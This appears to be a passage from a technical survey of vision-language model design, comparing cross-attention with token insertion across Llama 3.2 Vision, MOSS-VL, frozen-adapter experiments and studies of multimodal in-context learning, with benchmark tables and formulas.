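On video, the converted model scored 3.9% below the original on average when its words could attend only to the latest frame. Its weakest result was on MVBench, a set of questions about video, where it scored 59.5 against the original's 66.2. On other tests, the tokens after each frame preserved a surprising amount of information. Kyutai also trained a version further for live video captioning. With GPT-4o as the judge, this version at its best won 39.4% of comparisons on a test set of sports videos, while a specialised insertion model with more than twice as many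 parameters won 43.2%.

Cross-attention scored 1.4 points lower than token insertion on DocVQA in Kyutai's like-for-like test and 9.7 points lower in Nvidia's. The gap may be smaller in Kyutai's test because Kyutai put a cross-attention layer beside every self-attention layer and initialized it with that layer's weights, whereas Nvidia spread ten cross-attention layers over the whole model. The language models in the two tests also differ in size by a factor of 36. Kyutai trained the two methods under more similar settings than Nvidia did, although the insertion runs needed so much memory that the team had to halve their sequence length and double the number of sequences per update.

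The size of the gap Kyutai measured also suggests that older cross-attention models did badly for reasons other than cross-attention itself. Helium1 with cross-attention scored 85.8 on DocVQA, while mPLUG-Owl3, an earlier cross-attention model with a much larger language model, scored 55.9. Böhle and colleagues attribute the difference to the newer training pipeline.

### A frozen text model with 743 billion parameters

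In the Idefics2 study, token insertion into a frozen language model did worst, and the usual explanation was that a small connecting module can't learn enough. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues tested that explanation in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (October 2026), using GLM-5.2, a text-only model with 743 billion parameters. They connected it to Kimi K2.6's vision encoder and trained only a projector with 50 million parameters, less than 0.01% of the language model's size.

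The team started from Kimi K2.6's projector, which already fits Kimi's own language model, instead of from random values. Kimi's language model and GLM share about 95,000 tokens, so the team computed the linear map that best turns Kimi's embeddings of those tokens into GLM's and built it into the projector. The fit was rough, but it gave training a starting direction. The team then trained the projector on 131,072 image conversations written by another model, Kimi-K3.

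The answers in these conversations contained no reasoning, and the adapted model stopped reasoning before it answered. To undo this, Lee and colleagues added a round of reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers instead of training it to imitate given ones. This round used 16,384 mathematics problems rendered as pictures, so the model had to read the images to solve them.

The team tested GLM-5.2 and Nvidia's 550-billion-parameter Nemotron-3-Ultra, each with and without the images. MMMU-Pro is a harder version of MMMU, and BLINK tests visual perception, such as judging which of two points is closer to the camera.

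| Benchmark | Chance | GLM-5.2 without images | GLM-5.2 with images | Nemotron without images | Nemotron with images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 12.2 | 42.3 | 56.8 | 39.7 | 56.9 |
| MMMU | 26.4 | 63.6 | 71.4 | 60.9 | 67.3 |
| BLINK, one image | 41.9 | 41.7 | 50.9 | 41.2 | 56.6 |
| BLINK, several images | 37.1 | 37.8 | 39.6 | 38.1 | 46.9 |

The column without images is a control that most of the earlier comparisons lack. GLM-5.2 gets 42.3% on MMMU-Pro from the text of the questions alone, so the projector adds 14.5 points, for a total of 56.8%. That is still a large gain for such a small module. The projector also leaves the text model unchanged, so performance on plain text can't decline.

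When a question came with several images, GLM-5.2 gained only 1.8 points from them. In 44.5% of these cases its output contained no answer that the scoring software could extract, compared with 1.7% without the images, and the software then picked an option at random. If those random picks were right about 37.1% of the time, the model got

$$\frac{39.6 - 0.445 \times 37.1}{0.555} \approx 41.6\%$$

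of the remaining questions right, which is still close to chance. Missing answers are therefore only part of the problem. Nemotron, whose outputs had no usable answer in 30% of cases, gained 8.8 points from the images.

Lee and colleagues point to the training data, in which every conversation was about a single image. In a further experiment that supports this explanation, they trained the projector on 1,000 examples of one skill at a time and, for the BLINK questions, combined all the images into a single picture. Accuracy on matching the same point across two photographs rose from 26.2% to 56.4% with the language model still frozen. This shows that the projector can pass on the information needed to compare images, but a combined picture is an easier format than separate images in a prompt.

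The paper's claim about scale is weaker. Two unrelated models scored within 0.1 points of each other on MMMU-Pro, and Lee and colleagues conclude that the task, not the language model, sets the limit. But GLM-5.3, with the same recipe and somewhat different test settings, scored 62.9. In the smaller Qwen3 models, the score rose from 31.9 at 4 billion parameters to 45.3 at 14 billion, then fell to 43.4 at 32 billion. Each of the main results comes from a single training run.

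### Causes that nobody has separated

In the Idefics2 study, cross-attention did better than token insertion when parts of the model were frozen. This may be because separate layers are a better way to get image information into a frozen model, or because cross-attention had more than three times as many new weights to train. A fair test would give both designs the same number of new weights. Kyutai's version of cross-attention with shared weights adds no parameters and lost only a little accuracy, but Kyutai also trained the language model, so the result doesn't show how this version would perform with a frozen one.

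Unfreezing has a price and a benefit, and different studies measured different parts of them. DeepMind had found in 2022 that it hurt Flamingo's knowledge of facts. Dai and colleagues tested it on the 72B version of NVLM-X:

| Language model during final training | VQAv2 | MMMU | ChartQA | DocVQA | OCRBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 85.3 | 54.4 | 76.2 | 76.4 | 722 |
| Trained, with plain text mixed in | 85.2 | 57.4 | 82.9 | 82.9 | 828 |

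Training the language model helped with reading, made no difference on photographs, and did not damage the model's text skills. On four tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, NVLM-X averaged 2.5 points above the original Qwen2 model and NVLM-D 4.3 points above. Three other open models that use token insertion had lost between 6.3 and 6.9 points on the same tests. Dai and colleagues attribute the difference to the quality of the plain text in their training mixture, which GPT-4o had helped to polish. Forgetting thus seems to depend at least as much on the training data as on the design. It is unclear how much of NVLM's gain on text comes from learning to use images and how much from the extra text training.

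It is also uncertain how much updating the image vectors helps. In GLM-5.2, a simple classifier could tell object from background in the projector's output with an AUC of 0.96, and the language model's 78 layers together raised that by at most 0.03. This suggests that the image vectors need little further processing once they reach the language model, which would explain why Kyutai gained so little from updating them. However, telling object from background is much easier than reading an infographic, and cross-attention trailed token insertion most on infographics.

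Kyutai's experiments also all use the vision encoder from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, an insertion model, so the encoder's features may suit insertion better. An encoder trained within a cross-attention model might narrow the gap, but Kyutai did not try one. Lee and colleagues trained neither cross-attention layers for GLM-5.2 nor a version with an unfrozen language model, so their 56.8% does not show how much accuracy they lost by freezing the weights or inserting tokens.

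## 2024 to 2026: models that kept cross-attention

By 2024 most developers had moved to token insertion, but a few kept Flamingo's cross-attention. Meta used it to add image input to a trained text model while leaving that model unchanged. Other groups, many of them in China, used it to process long series of images or live video, where inserted tokens accumulate in the KV cache.

### Llama 3.2 Vision

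Meta released Llama 3.2 Vision on 25 September 2024 in two sizes, 11 billion and 90 billion parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report from that July, describes the design. Meta still considered its vision models unfinished then, so the report's scores are for earlier versions.

Meta gave four reasons for the design. It let Meta develop text and vision in parallel. It avoided the complications of training on text and images together, such as competition between the two kinds of data. Adding vision could not damage performance on plain text, because the text model's weights stay fixed. Finally, the model needs less compute to run because images do not pass through the language model's large feed-forward blocks. Meta's announcement, *Llama 3.2* (2024), promoted the third reason to developers, who could replace a Llama 3.1 text model with the matching vision model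 and keep all its text abilities.

The new layers are close copies of Flamingo's gated blocks. In the code that vLLM, a program for running language models, uses for Llama 3.2 Vision, the cross-attention half of each block computes

$$H' = H + \tanh(\alpha_{\text{attn}})\; m \odot \text{CrossAttention}(\text{Norm}(H), V)$$

Here $H$ holds the text vectors and $V$ the image features, and the feed-forward half has the same form. The mask $m$ is 0 for a text token that has no image to attend to and 1 otherwise. The new layers therefore leave a prompt without images unchanged, whatever their weights, and the output matches the text model's. Meta's guarantee covers only this case. Once a prompt contains an image, the new layers alter the text vectors, and the model may reason better or worse than the text model.

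Copies of the models' configuration files on Hugging Face list the position of every layer. The GPU-hours in the table come from Meta's model card, *Llama 3.2 11B Vision*, which covers both sizes.

| | 11B | 90B |
|---|---|---|
| Self-attention layers (frozen) | 32 | 80 |
| Cross-attention layers (trained) | 8 | 20 |
| Positions of the cross-attention layers, counting from 0 | 3, 8, 13 … 38 | 3, 8, 13 … 98 |
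| Length of a text vector | 4,096 | 8,192 |
| Total parameters | 10.6 billion | 88.8 billion |
| GPU-hours, pretraining | 147,000 | 885,000 |
| GPU-hours, second stage at higher resolution | 98,000 | 885,000 |
| GPU-hours, fine-tuning | 1,120 | 5,120 |

Flamingo-80B had 12 gated blocks for 80 language model layers, and Llama 3.2 90B has 20. Most of the weights added to Llama are in the blocks' feed-forward layers. With text vectors of length 8,192 and an inner width of 28,672, the three feed-forward matrices in each block have 3 × 8,192 × 28,672 ≈ 705 million entries, or 14 billion over 20 blocks. That is more than three quarters of the roughly 18 billion parameters that Meta added to its 70-billion-parameter text model.

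### Features from six depths of the encoder

Meta changed the image side more than the gated blocks. Its image encoder is a vision transformer with 630 million parameters, which Meta trained on 2.5 billion image-text pairs to match images with text. Encoders trained this way tend to lose fine detail about where things are, so Meta joined the features from layers 4, 8, 16, 24 and 31 to those of the final layer. Each of these six layers gives 1,280 numbers per image patch, for a total of 7,680. Meta also added eight gated self-attention layers, which brought the encoder to 850 million parameters. Unlike DeepMind, Meta kept training the encoder along with the cross-attention layers, because this improved results, especially on reading text.

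Llama 3.2 Vision has no Perceiver Resampler for images, so the number of visual tokens grows with image size. The software splits an image into at most four tiles. In the first training stage, each tile measured 336 × 336 pixels and produced 577 tokens (24 × 24 patches of 14 × 14 pixels, plus one summary vector), or 2,308 for four tiles. The released models use tiles of 560 × 560 pixels, which produce 1,601 tokens each and up to 6,404 per image, 100 times as many as in Flamingo.

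These features take up a lot of memory even though they stay out of the text sequence. In the 11B model, an image with four tiles fills 6,404 positions in each of eight cross-attention layers, or 51,232 in total. A text token fills one position in each of the 32 self-attention layers, so the image uses more of the KV cache than the text until the text exceeds 1,601 tokens. Token insertion would have needed four times as much memory for the same image.

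Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLaMA-3.2-Vision by Trimming Cross-attended Visual Features*, showed that many of the model's visual features are unnecessary. Each attention head in the first cross-attention layer picks the features it weights most heavily, and later layers use only the features that at least one head picked. With about half the features left, the 11B model scored 72.1 on SEED-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images, against 72.6 with all of them. The time to the first word fell by a fifth with 32 prompts at once, but by only 4% with a single prompt. None of the four tests focused on dense documents, where discarding features is most likely to do harm.

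### How Meta trained it

The recipe in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* has these stages:

1. Meta started from the finished text model and vision encoder, froze the text model, and trained the encoder and the cross-attention layers on six billion image-text pairs.
2. It continued on about 500 million images at higher resolution. Roughly 350 million came from the original pairs, selected for richer captions. The rest included screenshots with their HTML code, questions with answers, and synthetic charts, tables and equations.
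3. It replaced the frozen text model with the instruction-tuned version of the same model, also frozen, and fine-tuned the vision parts on conversations about images.
4. It trained the vision parts further on pairs of better and worse answers, and on explanations that the model had written itself and that led to the right result.

The third stage is unusual because the cross-attention layers had never been trained with the instruction-tuned weights. It presumably works because instruction tuning changes a language model's weights only slightly.

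Meta used no interleaved web pages, which DeepMind's ablation had found to be Flamingo's most valuable data. Its model card reports scores only for prompts without worked examples, so the models have a different purpose from Flamingo, which DeepMind built to learn tasks from examples in a prompt. To help the models read text in images, Meta added the text visible in an image to its caption and paired rendered document pages with their text. It also blurred faces and scanned all training images for known child abuse material, but outsiders cannot check either step because Meta has not released the data.

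Like Hugging Face with IDEFICS, Meta had numerical problems with the bf16 number format. Adding up gradients in bf16 made training unstable, so Meta switched to 32 bits for that step. Meta thinks small rounding errors probably compound because image features enter the language model at every cross-attention layer.

The table shows the released models before and after fine-tuning. The last column gives the July scores of a version that was built on Meta's largest text model and was not part of the September release.

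| Benchmark | 11B base | 90B base | 11B tuned | 90B tuned | 405B, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 66.8 | 73.6 | 75.2 | 78.1 | 80.2 |
| DocVQA | 62.3 | 70.7 | 88.4 | 90.1 | 92.6 |
| ChartQA | 39.4 | 54.2 | 83.4 | 85.5 | 85.8 |
| AI2D | 62.4 | 75.3 | 91.1 | 92.3 | 94.1 |
| MMMU | 41.7 | 49.3 | 50.7 | 60.3 | 64.5 |

The base and tuned columns are only roughly comparable, because Meta scored them on different parts of VQAv2 and DocVQA and let the tuned models reason step by step on ChartQA and MMMU. Within each pair of columns, the effect of size is clear. After tuning, the 90B model leads the 11B model by only 1.7 points on scanned documents and 2.1 on charts, but by 9.6 on MMMU, whose college-level questions need knowledge that comes from the language model. Cross-attention models can score well on documents. The 90B model reached 90.1 on DocVQA, well above the 82.9 of Nvidia's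 cross-attention model NVLM-X, which had half as many cross-attention layers and a frozen encoder.

Meta's July experiments also included a video adapter, which still used the Perceiver Resampler. It merged each group of 32 consecutive frames into one, so a 64-frame video reached the language model as two frames. For a three-minute video, that means sampling one frame about every three seconds and compressing each 90 seconds into a single set of features. The September models accept only text and images.

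### The licence, and Llama 4

Anyone who accepts Meta's licence can download the weights, use them commercially and modify them. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users need separate permission, and any model built with Llama or its outputs must have a name that begins with "Llama".

The acceptable use policy places an extra restriction on the vision models that does not apply to the text models released on the same day. Meta grants no rights to the vision models to individuals who live in the European Union or to companies with their principal place of business there, except as end users of products that contain the models. A company in Paris could use an American firm's application built on Llama 3.2 Vision, but it had no licence to fine-tune the model or build its own product with it. Meta gives no reason in the clause.

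Meta abandoned cross-attention in its next generation of models, Llama 4, released in April 2025. Llama 4 uses early fusion, in which text and image tokens enter one shared network, and Meta pretrained it on text, images and video together. Nine months earlier, Meta had given the complications of such joint training as one reason for choosing cross-attention. Meta could also no longer promise that adding image input would leave the text model unchanged, because the same weights now process both text and images.

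### Long image series and video

Flamingo runs its cross-attention before the frozen self-attention layer. Alibaba's mPLUG-Owl3, released with open weights in August 2024 and designed for long series of images, runs the two side by side. As *Towards LLM-Centric Multimodal Fusion* (2025), a survey of ways to connect language models to other kinds of data, describes it, each of these blocks computes text-only self-attention and text-to-image cross-attention at the same level, and adaptive gates then combine the results:

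$$Y' = Y + \text{Gate}\big(\text{SelfAttention}(Y),\ \text{CrossAttention}(Y, X)\big)$$

In mPLUG-Owl3, self-attention and cross-attention start from the same text vectors $Y$ and share a query projection, so the block needs fewer new weights than a separate cross-attention layer. Unlike Flamingo's fixed gates, its adaptive gate depends on the vectors it combines and can let more image information through at one word than at another. The text can also attend to several past images instead of only the latest. The model was still weak at reading, scoring 55.9 on DocVQA.

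EVLM, from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, also dates from 2024. Böhle and colleagues cite it as an attempt to improve cross-attention by adding learnable visual tokens. Like Llama 3.2 Vision, it uses features from several depths of the vision encoder.

StreamChat addresses a problem that arises only with live video. A model that takes its visual input when the user asks a question is already out of date by the time it finishes the answer. StreamChat instead refreshes the visual keys and values at every step of the answer. If $f(t)$ is the latest frame when the model writes word $t$, and $V_{f(t)}$ are that frame's features, the model computes

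$$p\big(y_t \mid y_{<t},\ V_{f(t)}\big)$$

During a five-second answer about a football match filmed at two frames per second, ten new frames arrive, and the end of the answer can mention a goal scored after the answer began. Token insertion makes this awkward, because each new frame would have to go into the middle of the sentence. StreamChat also gives the visual tokens their own feed-forward layers, which update them from layer to layer. Kyutai's tests of a similar update suggest that it adds little accuracy for the extra memory it uses.

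### The Audio Flamingo series

Nvidia applied the design to audio. In the first Audio Flamingo (February 2024), an audio encoder replaces the vision encoder, and gated cross-attention layers pass its features to a small language model. Audio Flamingo 2 (March 2025) keeps the cross-attention and extends the input to recordings of up to five minutes. Audio Flamingo 3 (July 2025) drops cross-attention and inserts the audio features into the text sequence. It also has a new audio encoder and a larger language model, so its better scores do not show that insertion works better than cross-attention for audio. Nvidia published the weights of all three models.

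### Fewer layers, chosen by depth

Two methods from 2026 change where the cross-attention layers go. *ViCA* (2026) starts from LLaVA-1.5, a token-insertion model, and lets the text attend to the image in only a few layers. In the 7-billion-parameter version these are layers 0, 1, 7 to 11 and 14 of 32, so the upper half of the network does not attend to the image. Meta spaced its cross-attention layers evenly almost to the top. The upper ones may contribute little, because *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (Palacios, Basile and colleagues, 2026) kept only the 11 cross-attention layers between positions 10 and 65 of the 90B model and lost no accuracy on average.

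*Hierarchical Pre-Training of Vision Encoders with Large Language Model* (2026) uses cross-attention to train a better vision encoder. It connects selected encoder layers to language model layers of corresponding depth, so early image features such as edges feed early language layers and more abstract features feed later ones. Llama 3.2 Vision, by contrast, joins features from six encoder depths into one long vector and gives that same vector to every cross-attention layer.

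### MOSS-VL: watching while answering

The most complete recent model in Flamingo's line is MOSS-VL, which a team led from Fudan University released in August 2026. According to the *MOSS-VL Technical Report* (2026), the language model has 36 self-attention layers from Qwen3-8B and 12 new gated cross-attention layers, one at every fourth position. The vision encoder comes from Qwen3-VL, a token-insertion model. Of the 11.3 billion parameters, 2.3 billion are in the cross-attention layers.

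Unlike Flamingo, MOSS-VL lets the text attend to all earlier images and frames. This had lowered scores in DeepMind's tests, but MOSS-VL also gives every visual token a position on the same timeline as the text. A text token at position $x$ has the coordinates $(x, x, x)$. A frame that follows the text at position $t$ gives the patch in row $a$ and column $b$ the coordinates

$$p_{a,b} = (t,\ t+a,\ t+b)$$

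If the text has reached position 9 when a frame of two rows and three columns arrives, the frame's patches run from (10, 10, 10) to (10, 11, 12), a closing marker takes position 13, and the text continues at 14. Cross-attention applies these coordinates to its queries and keys, so a word's attention can depend on how far back a frame is. Because the coordinates do not measure real time, the text also includes a short timestamp in seconds for each frame.

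When a new frame arrives, the model encodes it and appends its keys and values to the cross-attention cache, even in the middle of an answer. Unlike Kyutai's cache, which holds only the latest frame, this one grows with the length of the video. But each visual token takes up cache space in 12 layers, compared with 36 in a token-insertion model that uses the same language model.

Training began like Flamingo's, with the vision encoder and language model frozen. After that the team trained the whole model in three further stages, which included plain text, so MOSS-VL does not keep its text model intact as Meta's does. A last, short stage teaches the model when to speak. After every frame it predicts either a "silence" token or a "response" token followed by text. Silence is far more common, and with equal weights the model simply learned to stay silent. The team therefore weighted each of the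 two kinds $k$ by

$$\alpha_k = \frac{n_{\text{silence}} + n_{\text{response}}}{2\,n_k}$$

where $n_k$ is how often that kind occurs in the batch. With 95 silences and 5 responses, each silence counts 0.53 and each response 10, so both kinds have the same total weight of 50. A further factor then reduces the weight of decisions that the model already gets right with confidence.

The table compares MOSS-VL with Qwen3-VL-8B, which has the same underlying language model but uses token insertion.

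| Benchmark | MOSS-VL | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| BLINK (visual perception) | 78.0 | 69.1 |
| TOMATO (order and motion in video) | 39.5 | 34.6 |
| VideoMME (general video questions) | 68.1 | 71.4 |
| LVBench (long videos) | 51.1 | 58.0 |
| ChartQA | 87.8 | 89.6 |
| DocVQA | 89.6 | 96.1 |
| InfographicVQA | 68.9 | 83.4 |
| MMMU | 51.1 | 69.6 |
| MuirBench (questions about several images) | 39.9 | 64.4 |

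MOSS-VL does better on some tests of perception and timing but much worse on infographics, college-level questions (MMMU) and questions about several images (MuirBench). The team attributes the gaps on MMMU and on documents to the lack of a reasoning mode and to training aimed at live video. That may be right, since the two models were trained on different data, but cross-attention was also weak on infographics in Kyutai's controlled comparison. The MuirBench result is harder to explain, because text in MOSS-VL can attend to every earlier image.

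The speed advantage is better established. The team ran MOSS-VL and Qwen3-VL-8B on the same GPU with the same software and the same number of visual tokens. MOSS-VL produced its first word 2.8 times as fast with little visual input and 5.1 times as fast with the most. On identical videos, MOSS-VL processes about twice as many visual tokens because it does not merge neighbouring frames, but it was still never slower.

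MOSS-VL had the best average among open streaming models on three of four live-video benchmarks. On a test of speaking up unprompted at the right moment, it scored 66.0, against 37.5 for the next best model. No experiment separates the effect of the architecture from that of the last training stage, which trained the model in this skill. Cross-attention most directly enables the model to correct an answer while the scene changes, but no benchmark measures this ability yet, and the team shows it only in recorded demonstrations. The team released five sets of weights, the code for live use, and a description of each training stage, but not the training data.

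## 2023 to 2026: what outside study of the open models found

Researchers who have a model's weights can change its prompts in bulk, switch off single layers and read the activations passed between layers. Several groups did this with OpenFlamingo, IDEFICS and Llama 3.2 Vision, starting with in-context learning, the ability DeepMind had designed Flamingo for.

### Worked examples without their pictures

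Chen, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Can Multimodal Large Language Models Truly Perform Multimodal In-Context Learning?*, tested whether the images in a prompt's worked examples matter. They gave seven OpenFlamingo and IDEFICS models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, prompts containing 4 to 32 randomly chosen examples. In some runs they deleted the example images and kept the text. In others they replaced those images with plain white ones, or kept them and deleted the image the question was about.

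The table gives the 32-shot scores from the supplement to the conference version (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2025). GQA contains questions about objects and their relations.

| Model and task | Full prompt | No example images | White example images | No image for the final question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo-9B, VQAv2 | 52.7 | 53.2 | 52.1 | 37.7 |
| OpenFlamingo-9B, OK-VQA | 43.0 | 43.9 | 42.8 | 22.7 |
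| OpenFlamingo-9B, GQA | 37.9 | 38.2 | 38.0 | 31.4 |
| OpenFlamingo-9B, COCO | 100.5 | 98.9 | 96.9 | 4.9 |
| IDEFICS-9B, VQAv2 | 57.2 | 55.3 | 55.0 | 40.0 |
| IDEFICS-9B, OK-VQA | 51.9 | 49.0 | 50.2 | 28.7 |
| IDEFICS-9B, GQA | 41.9 | 40.9 | 41.4 | 33.5 |
| IDEFICS-9B, COCO | 105.6 | 90.7 | 96.8 | 3.0 |

Without the example images, OpenFlamingo-9B did slightly better on all three question-answering tasks. The last column shows that both models use images, but mainly the one they must describe or answer a question about.

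Changing the text lowered scores far more. If an example showed a road sign with the question "What sign is this?" and the answer "Turn left", Chen and colleagues replaced the answer with a wrong one that still suited the question ("No entry"), replaced the question with an unrelated one ("What kind of food is this?"), or replaced the answer with a random word ("Hello"). With 32 examples, OpenFlamingo-9B's VQAv2 score fell from 52.7 to 50.9 with the wrong but suitable answers, to 20.0 with the unrelated questions and to 0.0 with the random words.

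If removing the example images barely changes a score, the examples can't be teaching the model how a picture determines the answer, because the prompt no longer includes any pictures with their answers. The text still shows that answers should be a word or two long and that a question about a sign calls for the name of a sign. Alayrac and colleagues suspected in 2022 that examples mostly identify a task the model already knows.

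VQAv2 and COCO captioning are close to what the models learned in training, which leaves little to learn from the example pictures. A harder test would use made-up categories, as the *Frozen* team did with "dax" and "blicket", so that the answer could come only from the pictures.

### Is the attention mask to blame?

Chen and colleagues trace the result to Flamingo's attention mask, which lets information about the earlier pictures reach the final question only through the text of the examples. When they hid the visual tokens of the example images, the vectors in the last layer kept a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with those from the normal prompt. The similarity dropped much further when they hid the image for the final question.

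Little information about earlier pictures therefore gets through, but the mask may not be the reason. Qwen-VL, a token-insertion model in which every word can attend to every earlier image, behaved the same way. In the supplement, Chen and colleagues report that it scored 72.3% on VQAv2 with 16 complete examples and 75.9% when they removed the example images. They name training methods and training data as other possible causes.

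### Captions and categories

Baldassini, Shukor and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes Multimodal In-Context Learning Work?*, ran similar tests on IDEFICS-9B with twelve datasets, including some for classification. They also tried a harsher change, replacing the picture in each example with a random one from the same dataset but keeping the text. The table shows scores on seven of the datasets with 32 examples and with none. In CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the task is to identify the category of a photograph.

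| Task | No examples | Full examples | Example images deleted | Random example images | Random example questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 6.7 | 55.9 | 53.5 | 53.6 | 33.9 |
| OK-VQA | 10.3 | 43.7 | 42.6 | 41.5 | 20.3 |
| TextVQA | 7.7 | 26.5 | 24.4 | 24.1 | 22.9 |
| COCO | 38.9 | 104.6 | 82.9 | 29.6 | |
| Flickr30K | 19.4 | 61.9 | 54.2 | 37.8 | |
| CIFAR-100 | 40.0 | 51.2 | 40.6 | 4.8 | |
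| ImageNet | 17.0 | 25.8 | 17.8 | 3.0 | |

On VQAv2, the text of the examples raised the score from 6.7 to 53.5, and their images added another 2.4 points. The initial score was low because the model received no hint about the form of the answer. The same model scored 50.9 with Hugging Face's zero-shot prompt, which contained two examples without images.

The results differed for captioning and classification, where the example images mattered. Without them, IDEFICS-9B lost 22 points on COCO and did hardly better on CIFAR-100 than with no examples. Random images gave worse results than no examples at all on COCO, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, so the model was not ignoring the images. Baldassini and colleagues found that the model's captions in these runs fell back on the most common phrases in the dataset, and did so more often as the number of mismatched examples grew.

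One likely reason for the difference is that a question already narrows down the answer. "What colour is the bus?" followed by "red" is a useful example even without a photograph of a bus. In a captioning or classification example, the picture is the only input, so a mismatched picture teaches the model that text and picture are unrelated.

Baldassini and colleagues summarise their work as showing "little to no influence from the image modality". That is fair for question answering but wrong for the other tasks in their table. The summary by Chen and colleagues has the same problem. With four examples, their score for IDEFICS-9B on COCO fell from 97.5 to 67.8 when the example images were removed, but only to 88.8 when they were replaced with white images. Most of the loss therefore came from removing the image's place in each example, and the rest from losing its content.

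Changing the example images affected OpenFlamingo-9B's caption scores much less than IDEFICS-9B's. With 16 examples, OpenFlamingo scored 96.5 on COCO with the right images, 93.4 with none and 90.6 with random ones. On ImageNet with 32 examples, however, random images cut its score from 16.1 to 5.2. Both models have the same attention mask, so the mask can't explain the difference. Baldassini and colleagues suggest that OBELICS, with its longer and cleaner documents, made IDEFICS more responsive. The two models also differ in their language models and vision encoders, and Hugging Face trained IDEFICS on sequences of several image-caption pairs, the same format as a captioning prompt with examples. Nobody has trained the models that would separate these possible causes.

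### Similar examples and a simple vote

RICES, the method that picks examples similar to the test item, had produced some of the best few-shot results for both Flamingo and its replications. Baldassini and colleagues tested how much of the gain a far simpler method could explain. For each test item $q$ they computed its similarity to every available example $i$ from CLIP's vectors for images $I$ and texts $T$:

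$$S_{iq} = s(I_i, I_q) + s(T_i, T_q)$$

They took the examples with the highest similarity, as RICES does, but did not show them to IDEFICS. Instead, the examples voted, each for its own label $R_i$ and with a weight that grows with its similarity:

$$\text{answer} = \arg\max_{R}\ \sum_{i:\,R_i = R} e^{S_{iq}}$$

Suppose the three most similar photographs are two of beagles, with similarities of 0.80 and 0.82, and one of a fox, with 0.95. The label "beagle" gets 2.23 + 2.27 = 4.50 and "fox" gets 2.59, so the answer is "beagle". The method needs CLIP and the labels but no language model.

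| Task | IDEFICS-9B, 32 random examples | IDEFICS-9B, 32 similar examples | Vote among similar examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 51.2 | 77.2 | 80.8 |
| ImageNet | 25.8 | 76.0 | 78.9 |
| Hateful Memes (accuracy) | 53.8 | 62.6 | 60.2 |
| VQAv2 | 55.9 | 57.0 | 42.3 |
| COCO | 104.6 | 110.4 | 61.6 |

On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the vote beat the 9-billion-parameter model. Nearby labels may therefore explain part of the nearly ten points that Flamingo-80B gained on ImageNet with RICES, but DeepMind did not report such a vote, so the size of that part is unknown. The vote is useless for open-ended answers and captions, because the examples rarely contain the right answer word for word.

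The team also balanced the labels so that each Hateful Memes prompt held equal numbers of hateful and harmless memes. Accuracy with 32 similar examples then fell from 62.6 to 57.7, compared with 53.8 for random examples. More than half of the gain from RICES on this test therefore came from the mix of labels in the prompt. OpenFlamingo-9B's large RICES gain on the same dataset probably has a similar source.

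IDEFICS also tended to copy its last example. In question answering with examples similar to the query, its output exactly matched the last example's answer in 12% of cases, excluding yes/no answers. For captions, the share was 24% with four examples and 4% with 32. Reversing the order so that the least similar example came last reduced the copying but did not end it.

A model can score well on a few-shot test by copying from its examples. When Baldassini and colleagues deliberately chose examples whose answers resembled the correct one, IDEFICS-9B scored 83.0 on VQAv2 and 139.0 on COCO. Those scores are impossible to reach in practice, since choosing the examples requires knowing the answer, but they show how much a few-shot score can depend on the content of the examples.

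Chen and colleagues used the same observation to improve how examples are chosen. Their method first finds the candidates with the most similar images, then keeps those with the most similar questions. With eight examples, it raised OpenFlamingo-9B's score on OK-VQA from 41.6 with random examples to 45.6, compared with 43.9 for selection by image alone. On VQAv2 it did worse than image selection for the same model, but better for the smaller OpenFlamingo models and IDEFICS-9B. The benefit of selecting by image comes mainly from the text that accompanies the images. With the example images deleted, OpenFlamingo-9B kept its full gain from image selection on OK-VQA.

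In October 2026, *Watch and Learn* proposed teaching visual in-context learning by removing textual shortcuts.

### Which cross-attention layers matter

Llama 3.2 Vision takes in image information through separate cross-attention layers, so researchers can switch some of them off and leave the language model intact. Palacios and colleagues did this with the 90B model, where 20 of the 100 layers are cross-attention layers. They left on only the cross-attention layers within a chosen range of positions, or only those outside it, and tested the model on up to 5,000 questions from each of seven benchmarks. The scores are percentages of the full model's score.

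| Cross-attention layers left on | Number of layers | Multiple choice | Open-ended questions | Spatial questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions 10 to 65 | 11 | 108.5 | 96.8 | 96.7 | 103.5 |
| All except 10 to 65 | 9 | 34.0 | 45.0 | 50.5 | 39.5 |
| Positions 15 to 65 | 10 | 104.1 | 94.3 | 93.6 | 99.8 |
| All except 15 to 65 | 10 | 38.4 | 48.0 | 50.1 | 44.6 |

The lower two rows are the fairer comparison because both have ten layers. Position explains the difference between them, although the last row lacks two of the multiple-choice benchmarks.

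The outer cross-attention layers probably contributed almost nothing to the remaining score of about 40%. Palacios and colleagues also ran several token-insertion models with no image, and these kept between 49% and 64% of their normal scores on VQAv2 and GQA, the two open-ended tasks in the table. Llama with only its outer cross-attention layers kept 45% to 48% on average. It apparently did no better than a model that guesses from the question, and perhaps worse, since layers that normally work together may disturb the text when half of them are missing.

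Token-insertion models also use images mainly in their middle layers. When the team removed the image's influence from the first six of LLaVA-1.5-7B's 32 layers, the model kept more than 90% of its performance. When they blocked it in five layers at a time, performance fell most around layer 8. Palacios and colleagues explain this by what language models do at each depth. The early layers assemble word pieces into concepts, which image features don't need, and the late layers turn a finished answer into words. The middle layers represent meaning more abstractly, and there an image's features come to resemble the vectors of a caption describing it.

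If this is right, the middle layers should matter most on questions that nobody can answer without the picture. To measure how far a benchmark depends on images, the team defined its image reliance as

$$\text{IR} = \frac{\text{score with image} - \text{score without image}}{\text{score with image}}$$

Image reliance is the share of its score that a model loses without the images. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 67.8 on the school science questions of ScienceQA with the images and 64.3 without them, an image reliance of 5%. On CountBench, a counting test, it scored 45.6 and 2.4, an image reliance of 95%. The team averaged the measure over four other models to avoid depending on a single one. In Llama 3.2 Vision, the advantage of the middle cross-attention layers over the outer ones was larger on benchmarks with higher image reliance.

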